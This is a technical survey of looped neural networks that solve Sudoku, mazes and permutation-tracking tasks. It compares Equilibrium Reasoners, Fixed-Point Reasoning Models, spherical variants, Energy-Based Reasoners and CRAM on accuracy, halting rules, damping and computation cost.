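At 16 iterations, random starts raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 84.8% to 86.0%, and adding noise raised it to 86.4%. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the two changes together gained 1.9 points, so the effect is small but reliable. The gains on Maze-Unique were much larger. Random starts raised accuracy from 44.9% to 68.6%, and adding noise raised it to 82.2%. However, Huang and colleagues had deliberately weakened the maze network by cutting it to one layer and a quarter of the usual width, because larger networks solved nearly every maze and left too little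 room for improvement to compare methods.

### Four attractor landscapes

A puzzle's attractors and the size of their basins determine whether a longer run or a different starting state will help. Huang and colleagues ran the network on 256 Sudoku puzzles, using 512 random starting states for each, and distinguished four kinds of attractor landscape.

| Attractors for the puzzle | Why runs fail | More iterations | More starting states |
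|---|---|---|---|
| All decode to wrong answers | There is nothing correct to reach | No help | No help |
| Correct and wrong ones coexist | The run enters the wrong basin | Help only inside the correct basin | Help most |
| One correct one, with a small or weak basin | Few runs reach it, or they approach slowly | Help runs that have entered the basin | Help |
| One correct one, with a large and stable basin | The run stops too soon | Help most | Help little |

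Breadth scaling can find even a small basin. If 5% of random starting states lead to the correct answer, a sample of 128 has about a 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to 12% if only 0.1% of starting states lead there. The system then has to select the correct answer from the results of all the runs. In the 5% case, if the other 95% of runs all settle on the same wrong grid, a majority vote will almost certainly return that grid.

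Real landscapes can be much more irregular than the smooth bowls in the drawings. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) maps which starting states lead to which outcomes in Equilibrium Reasoners and describes the basins as fractal. At a fractal boundary, the basins interleave at every scale, so a tiny change in the starting state can change the answer. You therefore can't tell from the size of the correct basin whether a particular starting state is safely inside it.

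Some networks also lose correct answers when they run longer. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) ran a version of TRM with self-attention for 72 updates on Sudoku-Extreme. Accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 18 updates and fell to 58.1% by the end. In the second half of the run, the network changed its predictions for blank cells 77 times per puzzle on average and ended with slightly more wrong cells than it had at the halfway point. More depth can't fix this problem, because the network keeps changing its predictions without getting closer to a solution.

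### What more iterations and more starts achieved

Equilibrium Reasoners were trained with at most 16 iterations, but their accuracy kept improving well beyond that. On Sudoku-Extreme, they solved 86.4% of the puzzles with one run of 16 iterations, 93.0% with one run of 64, and 99.8% with 64 iterations from each of 128 starting states. The corresponding results on Maze-Unique were 82.2%, 88.9% and 93.0%.

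These gains suggest roughly why the 16-iteration runs failed on 13.6% of Sudokus. About half of those puzzles needed only more iterations, and nearly all the others needed a different starting state. For the remaining 0.2% or so, 128 attempts may not have found a correct attractor, or the selection rule may not have chosen it. Additional starting states helped only once each run had at least about four iterations, so the two kinds of scaling depend on each other.

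The abstract connects accuracy above 99% with unrolling the network to 40,000 layers, but the 99.8% result came from many shorter runs. A single run of 1,024 iterations, which has over 40,000 effective layers, solved 96.1% of a random sample of 2,048 puzzles. On the same sample, 128 starts of 64 iterations solved 97.9%. That is about 43 failures, compared with about 4 expected at 99.8%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 97.9% and 99.8% results may come from different rules for choosing among the runs.

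The method does not depend on one type of layer. The main Sudoku network mixes information between cells with a fixed set of weights instead of attention. When a transformer replaced this network, the changes to training raised accuracy from 72.0% to 74.7%, and more computation at test time raised it to 95.9%. However, Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Unique are narrow tests, and a simple hand-written energy function solves both.

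### Path independence

Starting a network from random states encourages it to end in the same long-run behaviour on a given input from every starting state. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) called this property path independence in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. Repeating z → (z + 1)/2 is path independent because it leads to 1 from any number. Repeating z → z + 1 is not, because the result depends on the starting number and the number of steps.

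Anil and colleagues measured the property by running a network twice on the same input, the second time starting from the state it had settled into on a different input. Their score is the cosine similarity of the two end states, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They trained networks on 9×9 mazes and tested them on larger ones. On 13×13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, even from starting states chosen to mislead it. A network with a score of 0.32 had an accuracy of 87%, which fell to zero when it started from misleading states.

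To test whether path independence was a cause of good results, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 networks that compute the running parity of a string of bits. Starting half of the examples from random states, or running the network for a random number of steps, raised both the path independence score and the accuracy on longer strings. Penalizing the network for ending in similar states lowered both. These changes may affect training in other ways too, but the results match the hypothesis.

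A network can be path independent without converging to a fixed point. One of Anil and colleagues' maze networks entered different cycles depending on which numerical method ran the updates, yet it had a path-independence score of 0.99 and solved over 99.9% of the mazes with either method. Path independence also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since every starting state could lead to the same wrong one. Anil and colleagues therefore limit their hypothesis to networks that already fit the training data.

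Complete path independence would also make breadth scaling useless, because all 128 starting states would give the same answer. The rise in Sudoku accuracy from 93.0% to 99.8% shows that Equilibrium Reasoners still depend on where they start for several percent of puzzles. Huang and colleagues measure this dependence as the average difference between the accuracy of one run and the mean accuracy of 128. Random starts reduced it from 3.58 points to 0.10 on Sudoku, and random starts with noise reduced it from 28.6 to 1.33 on mazes. Given how much restarts help on Sudoku, the 0.10 figure looks too small to have been calculated puzzle by puzzle. It may be a difference between averages over the whole test set, where puzzles that gain from a new start cancel out puzzles that lose.

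### When a small residual indicates a correct answer

A system that runs from 128 starting states must choose among the answers without knowing the solution. Majority voting uses only the decoded grids. Huang and colleagues also tried keeping the run with the smallest average residual over its last three iterations. With an ordinary TRM, selecting by residual could do worse than voting because some runs had converged very well to wrong answers. With a model trained using random starts and noise, it matched or beat voting for the same number of runs.

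Huang and colleagues also derive how small the residual has to be near a fixed point that decodes to the correct grid. Suppose that each update there shrinks distances by a factor a < 1. Let γ be the smallest lead that the correct digit has over its closest rival in any cell, and let G be the fastest rate at which such a lead can change as the state moves. By the earlier bound on the distance to a fixed point, the answer is certain to be correct if

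‖f(z; x) − z‖ < (1 − a)γ/G

With γ = 2 and G = 5, the residual has to be below 0.04 when a = 0.9 and below 0.004 when a = 0.99. But the condition assumes that the fixed point is correct, which is what the user wants to find out.

Training can make wrong fixed points rarer or less stable, even though the loss function does not include the residual. If the network settles on a wrong grid during training, the next segment starts from that state and the error is still large, so the weight update tends to change f so that the state moves away. The error is close to zero when the network settles on the correct grid, so the update changes f very little. Random starting states expose more of the wrong attractors to this process. As a result, a state that stays still is more likely to be correct.

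This correction applies only to the states and puzzles that training covers. Outside that range, a network's behaviour can change even on easier puzzles, as HRM's trouble with nearly complete grids shows. The ambiguous labels in Maze-Hard can also cause training to push a network away from a valid path.

The halting head could also be used to choose among runs, since it is trained directly to predict whether an answer is correct. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) adds noise to TRM's runs at test time. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that this method uses the halting head to choose among the noisy runs and reaches 98.75% on Sudoku-Extreme. Like the residual, the head is a learned signal that can fail on unfamiliar puzzles.

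Neither signal is necessary for Sudoku, because a short program can check whether a grid obeys the rules and keeps the given digits. A learned signal is more useful when no such program exists. Mini-ARC, a smaller version of the ARC puzzles with hidden rules, is closer to that case. An Equilibrium Reasoner scored 55.3% on it, compared with 48.4% for TRM and 44.9% for HRM. The Equilibrium Reasoner keeps its advantage, but the scores are far below those on Sudoku.

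## Fixed-Point Reasoners: stopping when the state stops changing

For their main results, TRM and the Equilibrium Reasoners ran for a preset number of iterations. Movahedi and colleagues built a similar puzzle solver, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), that stops when the residual is small. It therefore needs no halting head to predict when the answer is ready. FPRM has 7 million weights in a single two-layer transformer, and it keeps one state where TRM keeps two. The second state seems to add little accuracy. When Movahedi and colleagues removed it from TRM, mean accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme went from 70.4% to 70.1%, well within the variation between training runs.

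FPRM measures the residual relative to the size of the state:

r = ‖z − f(z; x)‖ / ‖f(z; x)‖

Here ‖v‖ is the largest absolute value in the list v. The network halts when r falls below 0.1, so one more full update would change each number in the state by less than a tenth of the state's largest absolute value. Without the division, a network could pass or fail the test just because the numbers in its state were small or large.

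### Bounded, contracting and still useful

A state can't settle if it grows forever. Each part of a transformer layer adds its output to the state, so thousands of repetitions can make the state's values enormous. HRM and TRM prevent this by rescaling the state after every addition, but Movahedi and colleagues argue that the rescaling makes very deep networks hard to train. FPRM rescales only the copy of the state that each part of a layer reads, and shrinks the state itself a little at every addition.

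At the start of training, the shrinking factors are 0.75 for each of the four additions in an iteration and 0.25 between iterations, so only about 8% of the old state (0.25 × 0.75⁴) passes straight through to the next iteration. The rest of the new state comes from the query, which the network mixes in again each time, and from the layers' outputs. If those outputs have a maximum length, the state's length is limited too, and in the long run it is at most the length of the encoded query plus a quarter of that maximum.

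Training diverged without the shrinking factors. FPRM with these factors averaged 86.2% on Sudoku-Extreme over three runs, while a version that also rescaled the state after every addition averaged 85.0%. The shrinking factors therefore seem to matter more than where the rescaling happens.

A bounded state can still wander or oscillate unless the update is a contraction. If the two layers together stretch the distance between any two states by at most a factor of 3, multiplying by 0.25 between iterations lowers that limit to 0.75, so the update is a contraction.

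A strong contraction, however, makes the network effectively shallow. With a contraction factor of 0.5, less than 0.1% of the state's initial distance from the fixed point remains after ten updates. Ten updates of FPRM are 20 effective layers, so a 20-layer network could give nearly the same result on every query, and running longer would add almost nothing. Movahedi and colleagues therefore don't force the update to contract. They start training with a small factor between iterations and let the network adjust it. Starting at 0.25 gave a best accuracy of 94.2% on Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 85.7% when starting at 0.75.

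### Damping an update that overshoots

Without a guaranteed contraction, the state may jump back and forth across a fixed point. Suppose each update multiplies the error (the state minus the fixed point) by −1.2. An error of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, and keeps growing in size. If the network instead averages the old state with the proposed new one, the error becomes ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1.2) = −0.1, and after another averaged step it is 0.01.

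Equilibrium Reasoners also use this damping. If η is the share of the new state in the average, damping changes an error multiplier m to 1 − η + ηm. When each step overshoots the fixed point, with m = −1.2 for example, any positive η below 0.91 makes the error shrink. When the state moves steadily away from the fixed point, with m = +1.2 for example, the new multiplier is 1 + 0.2η, which is above 1 for every positive η, so the error still grows.

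In a state with thousands of numbers, errors can also rotate, so a complex multiplier is used to describe both growth and rotation. For example, multiplying by 1.2i rotates the error by a quarter turn and enlarges it by 20%. Averaging the old and new states equally reduces the multiplier's size to 0.78, so the error shrinks. Movahedi and colleagues prove that a small enough η turns a fixed point into an attractor if the real part of every multiplier is below 1.

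Convergence can still be slow despite the guarantee. Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, give the example of a multiplier of 0.9 + 1.5i. With damping, the iteration converges only if η is below 0.089, and even at the best η it takes about 313 iterations to halve the error. Damping also slows updates that already converge without it. With η = 0.1, a multiplier of 0.5 becomes 0.95, so cutting the error to 1% takes 90 steps instead of 7.

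### Patience, and the price of accuracy

FPRM therefore starts with η = 1 and lowers it only when progress stalls. It tracks the smallest residual so far. After P consecutive iterations without a new minimum, it multiplies η by a decay rate γ and restarts the count. For the best Sudoku result, the *FPRM* model card lists γ = 0.997, P = 10 and a cap of 35,000 iterations.

In the example with an error multiplier of −1.2, η has to fall below 0.91. That takes one reduction with γ = 0.9, 10 with γ = 0.99, and 32 with γ = 0.997. With P = 10, those 32 reductions take 320 iterations without progress, though large steps during that time can still carry the state to a better grid. Movahedi and colleagues found that slower decay made runs longer and more accurate, while changing P from 5 to 10 made little difference.

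The headline figure of 94.2% is a best result, not an average. Three networks tested with γ = 0.99 averaged 80.6%, ranging from 75.1% to 85.0%. In a separate comparison, three runs with γ = 0.997 averaged 90.3%, and networks trained and tested without damping averaged 87.2%. When Zela and colleagues trained FPRM themselves, it reached 78.5%.

### Permutation tracking at four times the training length

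Tracking permutations of five items is a good test of adaptive depth because no fixed-depth transformer can do it for lists of every length unless TC⁰ = NC¹. The S5 version uses all 120 permutations, and the A5 version uses the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. Movahedi and colleagues trained on lists of up to 32 permutations and tested on lists of up to 128. The table gives the mean accuracy at length 128.

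| Network | A5 | S5 | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, with or without halting head | 45.8% | 39.4% | 320 without the head |
| TRM with convolution | 91.4% | 97.2% | 320 |
| TRM with convolution and halting head | 65.3% | 96.2% | Varies |
| FPRM | 98.1% | 98.8% | About 120 on A5, 140 on S5 |

The convolution lets each position combine its own data with data from the few positions just before it, which suits a task where each arrangement depends on the previous one. FPRM also has this convolution, which Movahedi and colleagues call essential for both designs, so the fair comparison is with the second row. There, FPRM leads by about 7 points on A5, but its lead on S5 is within the variation between runs.

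FPRM's clearer advantage is in halting. Its depth rose smoothly with list length, while its accuracy stayed high. With its halting head on, TRM also used more layers for longer lists on A5, but it lost 26 points of accuracy. On S5, only a few of the trained networks learned to adapt their depth, and the others used the whole budget.

The paper gives 120 and 140 as iterations, but they must be effective layers, because FPRM was capped at 128 iterations of two layers each on this task. Even so, 140 layers is more than the task needs, since Merrill and Sabharwal's looped construction uses 65. Movahedi and colleagues acknowledge that FPRM's depth grows faster than the logarithm of the length. A halting rule only determines when to stop running the method the network has learned, and nothing in the training rewards learning a faster method.

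Other looped networks do well on the same kind of task. Daulbaev and colleagues built one whose state is its current prediction, a set of probabilities for each position, so the residual measures how much the prediction is still changing. It got all 1,000 test sequences of length 128 right and stopped after 81 steps on average. Each step runs nine layers four times, so the network applies about 2,900 layers on average, although they are less than half as wide as FPRM's. The result comes from a single training run.

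Stopping at convergence works only if the finished answer is a fixed point, but a looped network can track permutations even when its answers are not fixed points. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) converted a language model with half a billion weights into a looped one and trained it so that iteration k outputs the arrangement after k moves. Each move swapped two items or changed nothing. After training on sequences of at most 32 moves, the model placed all five items correctly in 95.5% of 512-move sequences when it ran for exactly 512 iterations. A few iterations later, its accuracy was close to zero because the loop had not learned to keep a finished answer unchanged.

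PAR therefore needs a stop signal. The researchers trained the model's output layer to indicate whether the work was complete. Accuracy with this signal was 92.9%, compared with 93.2% for the same networks given the right number of iterations. PAR works on much longer lists than FPRM has been shown to handle, but its standard training requires the correct arrangement after every move, while FPRM's halting rule requires no such labels.

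### Sudoku puzzles with more empty cells

On Sudoku-Extreme, Movahedi and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of empty cells and allowed each network up to 4,788 effective layers. FPRM used more layers on puzzles with more empty cells. TRM without its halting head used all 4,788 layers on every puzzle. With the head, TRM also adapted the number of layers to the difficulty, but it used more layers than FPRM and was less accurate. The number of empty cells is a rough measure of difficulty, since two puzzles with the same number can require very different amounts of guessing.

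The residual also fell more slowly on harder puzzles, as it must for adaptive computation to be useful. Accuracy stopped rising at about the depth where the residual levelled off. The model had not halted on the hardest puzzles after 10,000 effective layers.

Adaptive stopping did not make FPRM use less computation than the ordinary TRM on Sudoku. TRM normally runs its two-layer block 336 times, whereas the median for FPRM was roughly 400 to 700 times, even with the faster decay of γ = 0.99. FPRM was more accurate, however, with a mean of 80.6% over three runs compared with 66.9% for TRM. FPRM saves computation only when compared with a TRM that is allowed many more iterations to raise its accuracy.

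The savings in layers also did not save time, because the computer processed puzzles in batches and kept finished puzzles in the batch until the last one halted. If 99 puzzles need 50 iterations each and one needs 5,000, the average is about 100, but the whole batch runs for 5,000. A program could replace finished puzzles with new ones, as HRM does during training, but Movahedi and colleagues left this for later work.

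FPRM's lead is smaller on other puzzles. It solved 87.0% of Maze-Hard in its best run and averaged 85.9% over three runs, compared with 84.9% for TRM. A larger fixed-point network, the Attractor Model, has a published score of 93.1%, though Movahedi and colleagues could not reproduce its results. They tested FPRM only on algorithmic tasks, so the experiments don't show whether the residual would be a good guide to when a language model should stop.

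### What a halt tells the user

A threshold of 0.1 is loose, and FPRM usually stops before it reaches a fixed point. Daulbaev and colleagues ran the released Sudoku network on 1,000 held-out puzzles, and it solved 89% of them. The residual, averaged over the whole state, had a median of 0.031 at the halt and was never below 0.001. When they let the network keep running on one solved puzzle, the residual stayed near 0.01.

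That puzzle also shows how the patience rule can fall short. Near the halt, the dominant error multiplier was −0.13 ± 1.03i. At η = 1, this multiplier would rotate the error by roughly a quarter turn and enlarge it by 4% per step. Any η below 0.966 would have made the error shrink, but η was about 0.99 when the network halted, so the error was still growing by about 3% per step. The grid was correct anyway, because the oscillation was too small to change a digit.

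A halt can therefore be informative even if the state has not converged. Zela and colleagues ran the same network on 1,000 Sudokus for up to 1,000 steps each. It halted on 91.5% of them, and 96.2% of those answers were right. It solved 88.0% of all the puzzles, so practically every run that failed to halt was wrong. A user could treat a missing halt on a Sudoku as a sign of failure.

On mazes, halting barely predicts whether the answer is correct. The released maze network halted on 95.9% of test mazes and was right on 86.8% of those, compared with 86.0% of all mazes. The ambiguous labels in Maze-Hard are one likely reason.

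### Moving the loop onto a sphere

In October 2026, Zela and colleagues published a version of FPRM in which the state of every cell always has length 1, so only its direction can change. Because the state can't grow, FPRM's shrinking factors are no longer needed. The network mixes in the query by rotating each cell's state a fraction λ of the way towards that cell's encoded input. It damps each update by rotating the state only a fraction η of the way towards the proposed state. It halts when the angle between the current and proposed states is less than about 8° for every cell.

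Keeping states on a sphere does not guarantee a fixed point, since rotating a circle moves every point on it. Rotating each state towards its input solves this by keeping the result away from the point opposite the input. The rest of the sphere can be flattened into a ball, where Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, provided that the layers' output never points exactly away from the input. Damping works under the same condition as in FPRM. Zela and colleagues also prove that if λ is close enough to 1, there is only one fixed point and practically every starting state leads to it.

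They tested this last result by changing λ in a trained Sudoku network and running it without damping from eight starting states on each of 32 puzzles. At the learned value of 0.47, all eight runs ended in the same state on 72% of the puzzles. Above 0.8, they did so on every puzzle. But on one puzzle that the network had solved from all eight starts, raising λ above 0.7 made every run converge quickly to a fixed point with a wrong answer. A network trained with a high λ might do better, but the result shows that making an update contract too strongly can lead it to a wrong answer.

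Two trained versions show the same trade-off. The network with λ = 0.47 solved 92.8% of Sudoku-Extreme, and on a sample of 512 puzzles it halted on 88% within 400 iterations, after 33 on average. A network with λ fixed at 0.1, which also trained for longer, solved 96.6% but halted on only 32% of the sample, after 254 iterations on average. With up to 1,000 steps, it halted on 75% of a larger sample, and all of those answers were correct. It also solved most of the puzzles where it never halted, so failure to halt is much weaker evidence of a wrong answer here than in FPRM.

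The score of 96.6% is not directly comparable with FPRM's 94.2%, because the spherical networks trained on variants of 5,000 puzzles instead of the usual 1,000. With 1,000 puzzles, the spherical version peaked at 87.0% and then fell to 12.2% by the end of training. When Zela and colleagues trained FPRM themselves, it reached about 78% on either set. The spherical version scored 87.9% on Maze-Hard and 59.1% on Mini-ARC, compared with 83.9% and 55.0% for the FPRM they trained. Each of these results comes from one training run.

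Zela and colleagues also replaced the damped steps at test time with Anderson acceleration, a standard method that combines several recent states so that their errors cancel. In the example with a multiplier of −1.2, two successive updates are enough to calculate the fixed point exactly. On Sudoku, this cut the median run of the more accurate spherical network from 435 steps to 37, with almost the same accuracy (95.3% compared with 95.9%). For the released FPRM, the average amount of computation hardly changed. The number of steps before halting therefore depends on the iteration method as well as the puzzle, so a long run doesn't by itself show that a puzzle is hard.

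## Energy-Based Reasoners and CRAM: one energy that refines, stops and selects

An energy can rank two settled answers, which FPRM's residual can't do, and it can also direct each step. In November 2026, two groups published puzzle solvers that use an energy in this way. Chen and colleagues compute the energy with a small transformer and call their network an Energy-Based Reasoner (EBR). Hoover and colleagues use a much simpler energy with no layers, and they retrained the EBR to compare the two.

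### Descent on a hidden state

Energy-Based Transformers and IRED lower the energy of a candidate answer, whereas an EBR lowers the energy of a hidden state, and a separate output layer converts that state into an answer. For Sudoku, the state has 256 numbers for each cell. A two-layer transformer takes the state and the clues and produces one number per cell, and the energy is the sum of these numbers. The whole model has 1.8 million weights, compared with 5 million for TRM.

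Each step adds some random noise to the state, moves it down the gradient of the energy, and rescales the numbers for each cell so that the state stays on a sphere. Chen and colleagues count 21 of these steps as one iteration. A run ends when the gradient along the sphere is shorter than 0.2, or after 64 iterations. This halting rule is similar to FPRM's residual test. After running from several random starting states, the EBR keeps the answer with the lowest final energy.

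As with the Energy-Based Transformer, training backpropagates through the descent steps, and the main part of the loss scores only the digits that the output layer reads from the state. Training does not directly require correct answers to have lower energy than wrong ones. Even so, runs that solved their Sudoku ended at lower energies than runs that failed. Choosing the lowest-energy run was almost as accurate as choosing with knowledge of the solution, and more accurate than choosing the run that had converged best.

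The ranking was less reliable on mazes. In an early version, each cell on the path lowered the energy, so a long detour could have a lower energy than the shortest route. Chen and colleagues fixed this by requiring each cell's contribution to be zero or more.

### Penalising wrong answers that settle

Equilibrium Reasoners destabilise wrong fixed points only as a side effect of training. Chen and colleagues add a term to the loss, called the convergence loss, that does so directly. Let r be the relative change in the state per step, averaged over the last two steps of an iteration. For Sudoku, the loss converts r into a score

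p = 1 / (1 + exp((r − 0.25)/0.05))

The score p is near 1 for a state that has settled and near 0 for one that is still moving. Training treats p as the network's estimate of the probability that its grid is correct. If r is 0.10, p is 0.95, and the loss is −ln(p), or 0.05, if the grid is correct and −ln(1 − p), or 3.05, if it is wrong. If r is 0.40, the loss is 3.05 if the grid is correct and 0.05 if it is wrong. The network can therefore reduce this loss by settling when the grid is correct and continuing to move when it is wrong.

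### Fewer steps and fewer starting states

An EBR solved 99.4% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with one run each, and 99.9% when it kept the lowest-energy answer from five runs. Hoover and colleagues, an independent group, reproduced the main result: they retrained the model three times, and it averaged 99.85% with five runs.

Training used at most four iterations per puzzle, but accuracy kept rising in longer runs, from 92.0% after 8 iterations to 96.8% after 16 and 99.4% after 64. Additional starting states helped less than they would if failures were random. If every run had the same 0.6% chance of failing, three runs would all fail on about one puzzle in five million, but the best of three runs was wrong on about one in 670. Since selection by energy was nearly perfect, most of these failures must be on puzzles that the network gets wrong from almost any starting state.

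The halting rule cut the average run from 64 iterations to 5.6 and reduced FLOPs by a factor of 10.8 without lowering accuracy. The threshold needs little tuning, since raising it from 0.2 to 1 shortened the average run to 3.5 iterations and left single-run accuracy at 99.4%. Raising it to 5 reduced accuracy to 74.2%.

Chen and colleagues also report that the EBR uses up to 345 times less computation than an Equilibrium Reasoner of similar accuracy. By their figures, a factor of 16 comes from running the EBR from 8 starting states instead of 128, a factor of 2 from halving the computation in each iteration, and the remaining factor of 10.8 from stopping early. The Equilibrium Reasoner ran all 64 iterations from every starting state, although it has a halting head that could have stopped some runs early.

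### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of the design matter, Chen and colleagues changed them one at a time and retrained the network on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Version | One run | Best of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| EBR | 98.96% | 99.79% |
| With a fixed step size in training | 97.59% | 99.39% |
| With a halting head in place of the convergence loss | 92.42% | 95.56% |
| With a directly learned update in place of the energy | 60.05% | 76.59% |
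| Without the convergence loss | 45.32% | 63.12% |

The drop to 60.05% shows that the energy is important within this design, but a solver doesn't necessarily need one, since TRM learns its update directly and solves 87.4%. The version without an energy kept the EBR's noise, single state and other settings, which may not suit a directly learned update. Each row also comes from one training run.

Removing the convergence loss hurt performance even more, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Training moves on from a puzzle once the state has settled, so the network needs a reliable signal that it has finished. An ordinary halting head recovered 47 of the 54 lost points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having any trained signal, and a smaller part from tying it to convergence.

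During training, the version that reached 99.4% also runs from two starting states and learns only from the run that ends closer to the solution. If a puzzle has several solutions, training can also compare the run with the valid solution it came closest to. This avoids the problem that made Energy-Based Transformers blend several correct images into one. In the eight-queens puzzle, where the queens must not attack one another, the two changes together raised single-run accuracy from 65.4% to 100%.

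Chen and colleagues also report that 20 runs of the EBR found 92.0% of the distinct solutions on 10×10 boards, compared with 57.5% for GRAM, another looped network that makes random choices as it runs. This lead seems to come from differences in how the two groups evaluated their models. When Hoover and colleagues retrained both networks and scored them with the same program, the EBR found 92.5% and GRAM found 92.9%.

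### Writing rules as an energy

Hoover and colleagues start from an older method, in which a person writes the rules of a problem as penalties. Hopfield and Tank (1985), in *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems*, used it for the travelling salesman problem. For 10 cities, their network has 100 units arranged in a square, with a row for each city and a column for each position in the tour. If the unit in row C and column 1 is on, the tour starts in city C. A valid tour has exactly one unit on in each row and each column. For n cities, the energy is

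E = A × (pairs of units on in the same row) + B × (pairs on in the same column) + ½C × (units on − n)² + D × (length of the tour)

The first three terms are zero for every valid tour, so among valid tours the shortest has the lowest energy. Because no term multiplies more than two units together, the formula gives the connection weights directly, and Hopfield's network can descend the energy without training.

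In a simulation with 10 cities, 16 of 20 starting states led to valid tours, and about half the runs found one of the two shortest tours out of 181,440. The units could take any value between off and on, so a city could be partly in position 5 and partly in position 6 until its neighbours settled. When Hopfield and Tank restricted the units to off or on, the tours were little better than random.

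Other researchers had trouble repeating this success. Wilson and Pawley (1988), in *On the stability of the Travelling Salesman Problem algorithm*, tried to extend the method to larger problems and failed. According to Smith (1999), in *Neural Networks for Combinatorial Optimization*, they then returned to the original 10 cities and the published settings, but only 15 of 100 runs produced a valid tour. Another 45 froze in invalid states, and 40 had not converged after 1,000 iterations. A misprint may explain these failures. Paielli (1988), in *Simulation tests of the optimization method of Hopfield and Tank*, reports that one key parameter in the original paper was apparently off by a factor of about 10,000, and that the network works generally as claimed with a reasonable value.

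Correcting the parameter doesn't remove the conflict between the penalties and the length of the tour. If D is large, the network produces shorter routes that break the rules. A smaller D gives valid but longer tours, and at D = 0 distance has no effect. In *Traveling Salesman Heuristics and Embedding Dimension in the Hopfield Model*, Kahng found that for every tour to be valid, D has to shrink relative to the penalties as the number of cities grows.

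Sudoku avoids this conflict because it has rules but no length or cost to minimise.

### CRAM: learning the penalties from solved puzzles

Hoover and colleagues' model, the Compact Reasoning Associative Memory (CRAM), learns the penalties from examples. Its state gives each cell i a list pᵢ of probabilities, one for each value the cell could take. The energy is

E(p) = (1/β) Σᵢ pᵢ·log pᵢ + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢᵀKᵢⱼpⱼ + Σᵢ Bᵢ·pᵢ

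Kᵢⱼ is a table with an energy for every pair of values in cells i and j, so in Sudoku it has nine rows and nine columns. Bᵢ lists an energy for each value of cell i on its own. The first term is lowest when the cells are undecided, and β controls its strength. Once every cell has settled on one value, this term is zero and the total energy is the sum of the K and B entries for the chosen values.

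For Sudoku, CRAM has 263,169 costs, which all start at zero, and nothing in the model specifies which cells share a row, column or box. Training uses a method called pseudolikelihood. It takes a solved grid and considers changing one cell at a time while every other cell stays correct. If x is the solved grid, the model gives the correct digit in cell i the probability

P = exp(−E(x)) / Σₐ exp(−E(x with digit a in cell i))

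Training adjusts the costs to raise the average logarithm of P over the blank cells.

A small calculation shows how this teaches the rules. If you change one cell of a solved Sudoku, four of the eight wrong digits clash with two other cells, and the other four clash with three. If each clash costs c, then

P = 1 / (1 + 4e^(−2c) + 4e^(−3c))

This is 11% when c = 0, 57% when c = 1 and 92% when c = 2, so training increases the cost of a clash. No rule links two cells that share no row, column or box, and a penalty on the size of the costs keeps the costs between them at zero. In every training run, CRAM learned positive costs for equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, so a person can read the rules of Sudoku from its weights.

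CRAM trains quickly because it never has to solve a puzzle during training. It takes 32 updates and 42 milliseconds on one H200 processor, whereas the EBR took 2.8 hours. The 42 milliseconds exclude a start-up time of under a second, but CRAM is still thousands of times faster with it included. Much of this speedup comes from the training method. When Hoover and colleagues trained the same energy by working back through ten steps of descent, it solved only 48.8% of the puzzles after about five hours.

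CRAM also needs fewer examples. It reached 98% accuracy with 30 different puzzles, each with 99 variants, while the EBR needed 700. But with fewer than ten puzzles, TRM did better than both, and CRAM settled on many wrong grids.

### Noisy search and a threshold on the energy

Pseudolikelihood compares a solution only with grids that differ from it in one cell. At best, this makes the solution a local minimum, and a search that always goes downhill can still get stuck in another one.

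CRAM therefore uses a noisy search. It works on four boards independently, each with the clues fixed and the blank cells initially filled with random digits. Each move picks a random cell from those with unusually high energy and draws a new digit for it, with lower-energy digits more likely. The new digit is occasionally worse than the old one, which lets the board escape a local minimum.

The search stops when any board's energy is at most 0.001 above the highest energy among the training solutions. This works for Sudoku because all the solved grids have energies within 0.0002 of zero, and a single clash raises the energy well above the threshold. The halting test in effect checks whether a board obeys the rules of Sudoku, a check learned from examples, while the EBR's test checks only whether the state has settled.

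CRAM solved 99.996% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles. Of 1,238,358 searches across three trained models, 51 ran out of computing budget and none stopped at a wrong grid. Hoover and colleagues also measured how often other halting rules stop at a wrong answer. They ran each looped network once per puzzle. Their comparison includes Tiny Recursive Message Passing (TRMP), another small looped solver.

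| Model and halting rule | Sudoku-Extreme: halted | Wrong when halted | Maze-Unique: halted | Wrong when halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, halting head | 54.5% | 0.62% | 21.4% | 0.16% |
| TRM, halting head | 85.8% | 2.37% | 99.9% | 3.54% |
| Equilibrium Reasoner, halting head | 87.5% | 1.61% | 66.0% | 1.06% |
| TRMP, halting head | 93.8% | 0.05% | 91.2% | 0.73% |
| EBR, small gradient | 99.35% | 0.21% | No rule | No rule |
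| CRAM | 99.996% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The looped networks' error rates range from 0.05% to 3.54%, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what share of puzzles each network halted on. HRM halts on only about a fifth of mazes, but it is rarely wrong when it does. The EBR has no entry for mazes because its gradient stays near 2 even when the answer is correct, so a threshold of 0.2 would never stop it.

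CRAM gets its perfect record on mazes by starting with every open cell marked as part of the path and removing a cell at a dead end with each move. It stops when no single change would lower the energy, not when the energy reaches a threshold. This starting point is essential, because a board with no path marked had a lower energy than the solution on every maze that Hoover and colleagues checked during development. So although the energy guides the search on mazes, it can't be used to select the answer, because CRAM could return the empty board if it ran from several starting states and kept the lowest-energy result.

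### Saving steps without tracking difficulty

Chen and colleagues write on their project page that, with early stopping, easy puzzles finish in a few steps and hard ones run longer. Hoover and colleagues tested this on 10,000 Sudokus, grouped by the dataset's difficulty rating. CRAM's median computation was 22 times higher for the hardest group than for the easiest. The EBR's median varied by a factor of only about 1.3, from 3.3 × 10¹¹ to 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs across the groups.

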